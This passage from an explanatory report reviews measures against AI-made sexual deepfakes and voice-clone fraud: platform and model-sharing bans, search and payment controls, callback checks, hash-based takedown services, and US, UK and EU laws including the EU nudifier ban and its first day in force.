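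This seems right for casual users but less convincing for the operator of a nudify site, who needs only one capable model and has a business reason to look for it. Safeguards on future models would still limit such an operator to older technology and less realistic pictures.

### Websites that share models

In May 2025, after new laws and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. The publication 404 Media called the ban a major blow to non-consensual AI pornography. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

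If those 5,000 are comparable with the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, about one model in seven reappeared in that transfer. That would make the ban a success, though nobody knows how many copies people kept on their own computers.

Hugging Face's rules also forbid sexual content made without consent. The research group AI Forensics audited "Spaces", small apps that run on Hugging Face's website, and found that only 3% of those it checked moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. The article also points out that banning a nudify app leaves its underlying model online for other apps to use.

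The total number of abusive models is unknown. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models on the two websites by searching for words such as "undress" and "teen". But their search words also included "realistic" and "girl", which would match many harmless models.

### App stores, search engines and payment companies

Reports disagree about whether app stores keep out apps for making nudes. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps specifically for this purpose in Apple's or Google's store and concluded that the ban there was apparently working. Four months later, ISD easily found such apps in both stores. The difference could be because some of them present themselves as general photo editors. The apps later disappeared from ISD's searches, which suggests that the stores can remove such apps when they look for them.

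Offlimits found that Google's first results included pages that compared and promoted nudify websites. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that reports on women, said Google had promised in 2024 to remove such links or rank them lower, but the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar found that Google was falling behind. Search engines supply about a quarter of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites, so better filtering could noticeably reduce traffic, though it wouldn't stop people who already know the address.

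Search engines can also keep listing a website's pages after it goes offline. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, looked up all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites that host or promote sexual deepfakes and similar material. For 26 members, Google still listed pages from websites that were no longer online, for instance because authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop a site's pages automatically after a seizure, which seems easy to do and hard to object to.

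The study's headline result is that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, a category that covers more than manipulated images found online. Eight members, all women, had such an image online at the time. The rest of the 50 affected members had, for example, a page with their name and portrait beside a link to a nudify tool, or an old search result for content that may never have existed.

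Meta blocks searches for "nudify" and is suing one company that advertised nudify tools on its platforms, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. Ads for these tools continued to appear. A large platform may remove thousands of ads and still show thousands more, so the number removed is a poor measure of what users see.

Lawsuits can take sites offline. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of them had shut down or blocked visitors from California. Yet the market as a whole was still large in 2026, according to ISD's visitor figures. To show that enforcement reduces abuse rather than moving it, researchers would need to measure total traffic before and after a shutdown, including traffic to replacement sites.

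Payment companies can act faster than a court. Civitai's change of policy shows how much influence they have over a business that wants to keep accepting card payments. They have less influence over sites that accept cryptocurrency, though each extra step a curious teenager has to take to make a picture probably loses the site some customers.

### Phone calls and bank transfers

The simplest defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and call the person on a number you already have. This works however good the clone is, because the criminal doesn't control that number. Companies can make it a rule that nobody changes bank details or sends a large sum until a colleague has called back to confirm the request, so that a junior employee doesn't need the courage to doubt the boss.

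The FBI also recommends that families agree on a secret word, which a criminal can't extract from recordings of someone's voice. But a frightened grandparent may forget to ask for it, or accept a head injury as the caller's excuse for not knowing it. Researchers don't seem to have tested how often families use the word under pressure. Calling back is probably more reliable because only one person has to remember what to do.

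Phone companies can block calls that display a false number. Many American carriers attach a digital signature to the caller's number, and British networks block many calls from abroad that display a British number. These measures verify the number rather than the speaker, so they don't stop a fraudster who calls from a genuine number or through a messaging app.

British banks may delay a transfer by up to another 72 hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. That gives a victim time to check whether a grandchild is really in jail. The delay helps much less with romance and investment fraud, because the victim may have trusted the criminal for months and will insist that the payment is genuine. For such cases, Singapore passed a law in 2025 that lets police order banks to restrict someone's transactions for up to 30 days, even if that person objects. This could protect a pensioner's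 savings, but it is a serious intrusion if the police are wrong.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, which gives both a reason to look for suspicious accounts. In the first months, victims got back more than four-fifths of the money lost in cases the rules covered, according to the payments regulator. Banks can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

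The British rules have important gaps for AI-related fraud. They exclude international transfers and larger companies, so they would not have helped Arup. They also exclude transfers to an account the victim controls, such as one at a cryptocurrency exchange, and investment scams often start with such a transfer. American law generally protects customers when a thief moves their money, but not when a thief persuades them to move it themselves.

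The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is considering whether to change its rules on impersonation because platforms' ad-targeting systems may also help scammers find victims. It asked for public comments on the question in September 2026.

### Getting an image taken down

StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, helps adults stop the spread of an intimate image without sending it to anyone. Software on the victim's device calculates the image's hash. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which look for matches on their platforms. NCMEC, the American child protection centre, runs a similar service for images of people under 18.

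Hash matching works best for an image that the victim has a copy of, such as one a blackmailer has sent. It can't find a fake the victim has never seen or one made later, and its reach depends on which companies take part. Digital Watch reports that the UK government wants all platforms to remove an image that someone has flagged once and keep it blocked.

Legal pressure can make platforms react much faster. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by posting 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright violations, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to remove, and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the test covered only one platform and a small number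 of images.

Sextortion victims who look for help can be scammed again. In October 2026, a court temporarily halted a company that charged people for help with sextortion. The FTC (2026) accuses it of falsely claiming that it would identify the blackmailers and end the attacks.

### What the law prohibits

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers deepfakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture, as well as threats to publish. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act doesn't make it a crime to create a deepfake of an adult and keep it.

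Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request must identify the image and include contact details and a signed statement that the person depicted didn't consent. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that a victim whose request goes unanswered can report the platform to the agency. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation.

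Enforcement of the Act has only begun. In April 2026, an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under it, and in May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish the share of requests they meet within 48 hours, which would be the obvious measure of success.

**United Kingdom.** Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been a specific offence in England and Wales since January 2024, and creating or requesting one since February 2026. The creation offence applies even if the maker never shows the picture to anyone, but it is hard to enforce because the police will rarely learn of such a picture. The UK also plans to ban nudify tools by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web.

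The European Union's ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. A provider breaks the law if it offers a system for making such content, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such content "without requiring significant technical modification". A parallel ban covers child abuse material.

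The ban covers less than its publicity suggests. The explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so many of the bikini edits that users requested from Grok would have fallen outside the ban. The ban on use applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It probably doesn't cover a pupil who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph, although national criminal law may.

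It is also unclear whether the ban covers all open-weight models. It seems to cover a model that makes such images as soon as someone runs it, but it may not cover one that first needs an add-on, depending on whether installing the add-on counts as a significant modification. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

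In 2025 the Danish government proposed giving everyone a right, similar to copyright, over realistic imitations of their face, voice and body, with exceptions for satire and parody. The Fuller Project, in an undated article, describes this as already law. Such a right would cover fakes that aren't sexual, such as a cloned voice in an advert. It might also get faster results than a platform's own rules, given how quickly X responded to copyright complaints. But the person imitated would still have to find the fake and complain.

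| Place | Publishing an intimate deepfake | Making one of an adult | Offering a nudify tool | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal law) | Crime | Not a specific offence | Not a specific offence | 48 hours |
| UK | Crime | Crime | Ban planned | 48 hours |
| EU | Countries must make it a crime by June 2027 | Ban on professional use of AI for this | Banned | None |

### The first day of the EU ban

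Nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The only one that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

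Mantzarlis and a colleague also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude for free. Most sites relied on users to tick a box or dismiss a warning about consent. The picture didn't show a real person, so accepting it wasn't necessarily illegal, and a site could claim it would have rejected a real photograph. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators inspect how the sites process uploads, or get legal permission to test the sites with photographs donated by volunteers.

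One day is too little time to judge a law, but not every country was ready to enforce the ban. Austria hadn't yet named an authority to do it, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026). Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. The Commission did ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services.

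### Wrongful removals, lawful speech and offshore sites

Civil liberties groups have warned that people will use the Take It Down Act to remove lawful material, such as consensual pornography or an embarrassing news photograph. A platform has 48 hours to decide, and it risks a fine if it wrongly leaves an image up but is protected from liability if it wrongly removes one in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal and sets no specific penalty for a false request.

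Supporters can reply that the Act covers a narrow category of images and that a victim suffers more from a week's delay than most posters would from a mistaken removal. Those points justify a fast first decision but not the lack of an appeal, which Congress could add without slowing removals.

Bans on tools raise a different problem, because a model needs much the same abilities to make a consensual nude as an abusive one. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, thinks people should shun nudify apps but calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad" and says it clearly violates the constitutional right to free speech. Writing the law more narrowly can reduce this problem. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin research and campaign group, urged the EU to target only systems without adequate safeguards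 and to leave out pictures of invented people. The final EU text largely does both and also exempts medical uses and unrealistic art.

Offshore websites may ignore these laws. Shultz and colleagues point out that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often abroad, while the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They propose that app stores, payment companies, hosts and the firms that register web addresses be required to check whom they serve. This is promising because nudify sites still depend on companies that regulators can reach. Mantzarlis found that these sites use Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two send customers' photographs to a model labelled as Alibaba's Qwen, which is open-weight.

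The UK government also plans to tell internet providers when they should block access to sites that refuse to comply. Many people know how to get around a block by routing their connection through another country, but a teenager who wants a quick, free fake picture of a classmate may not bother.
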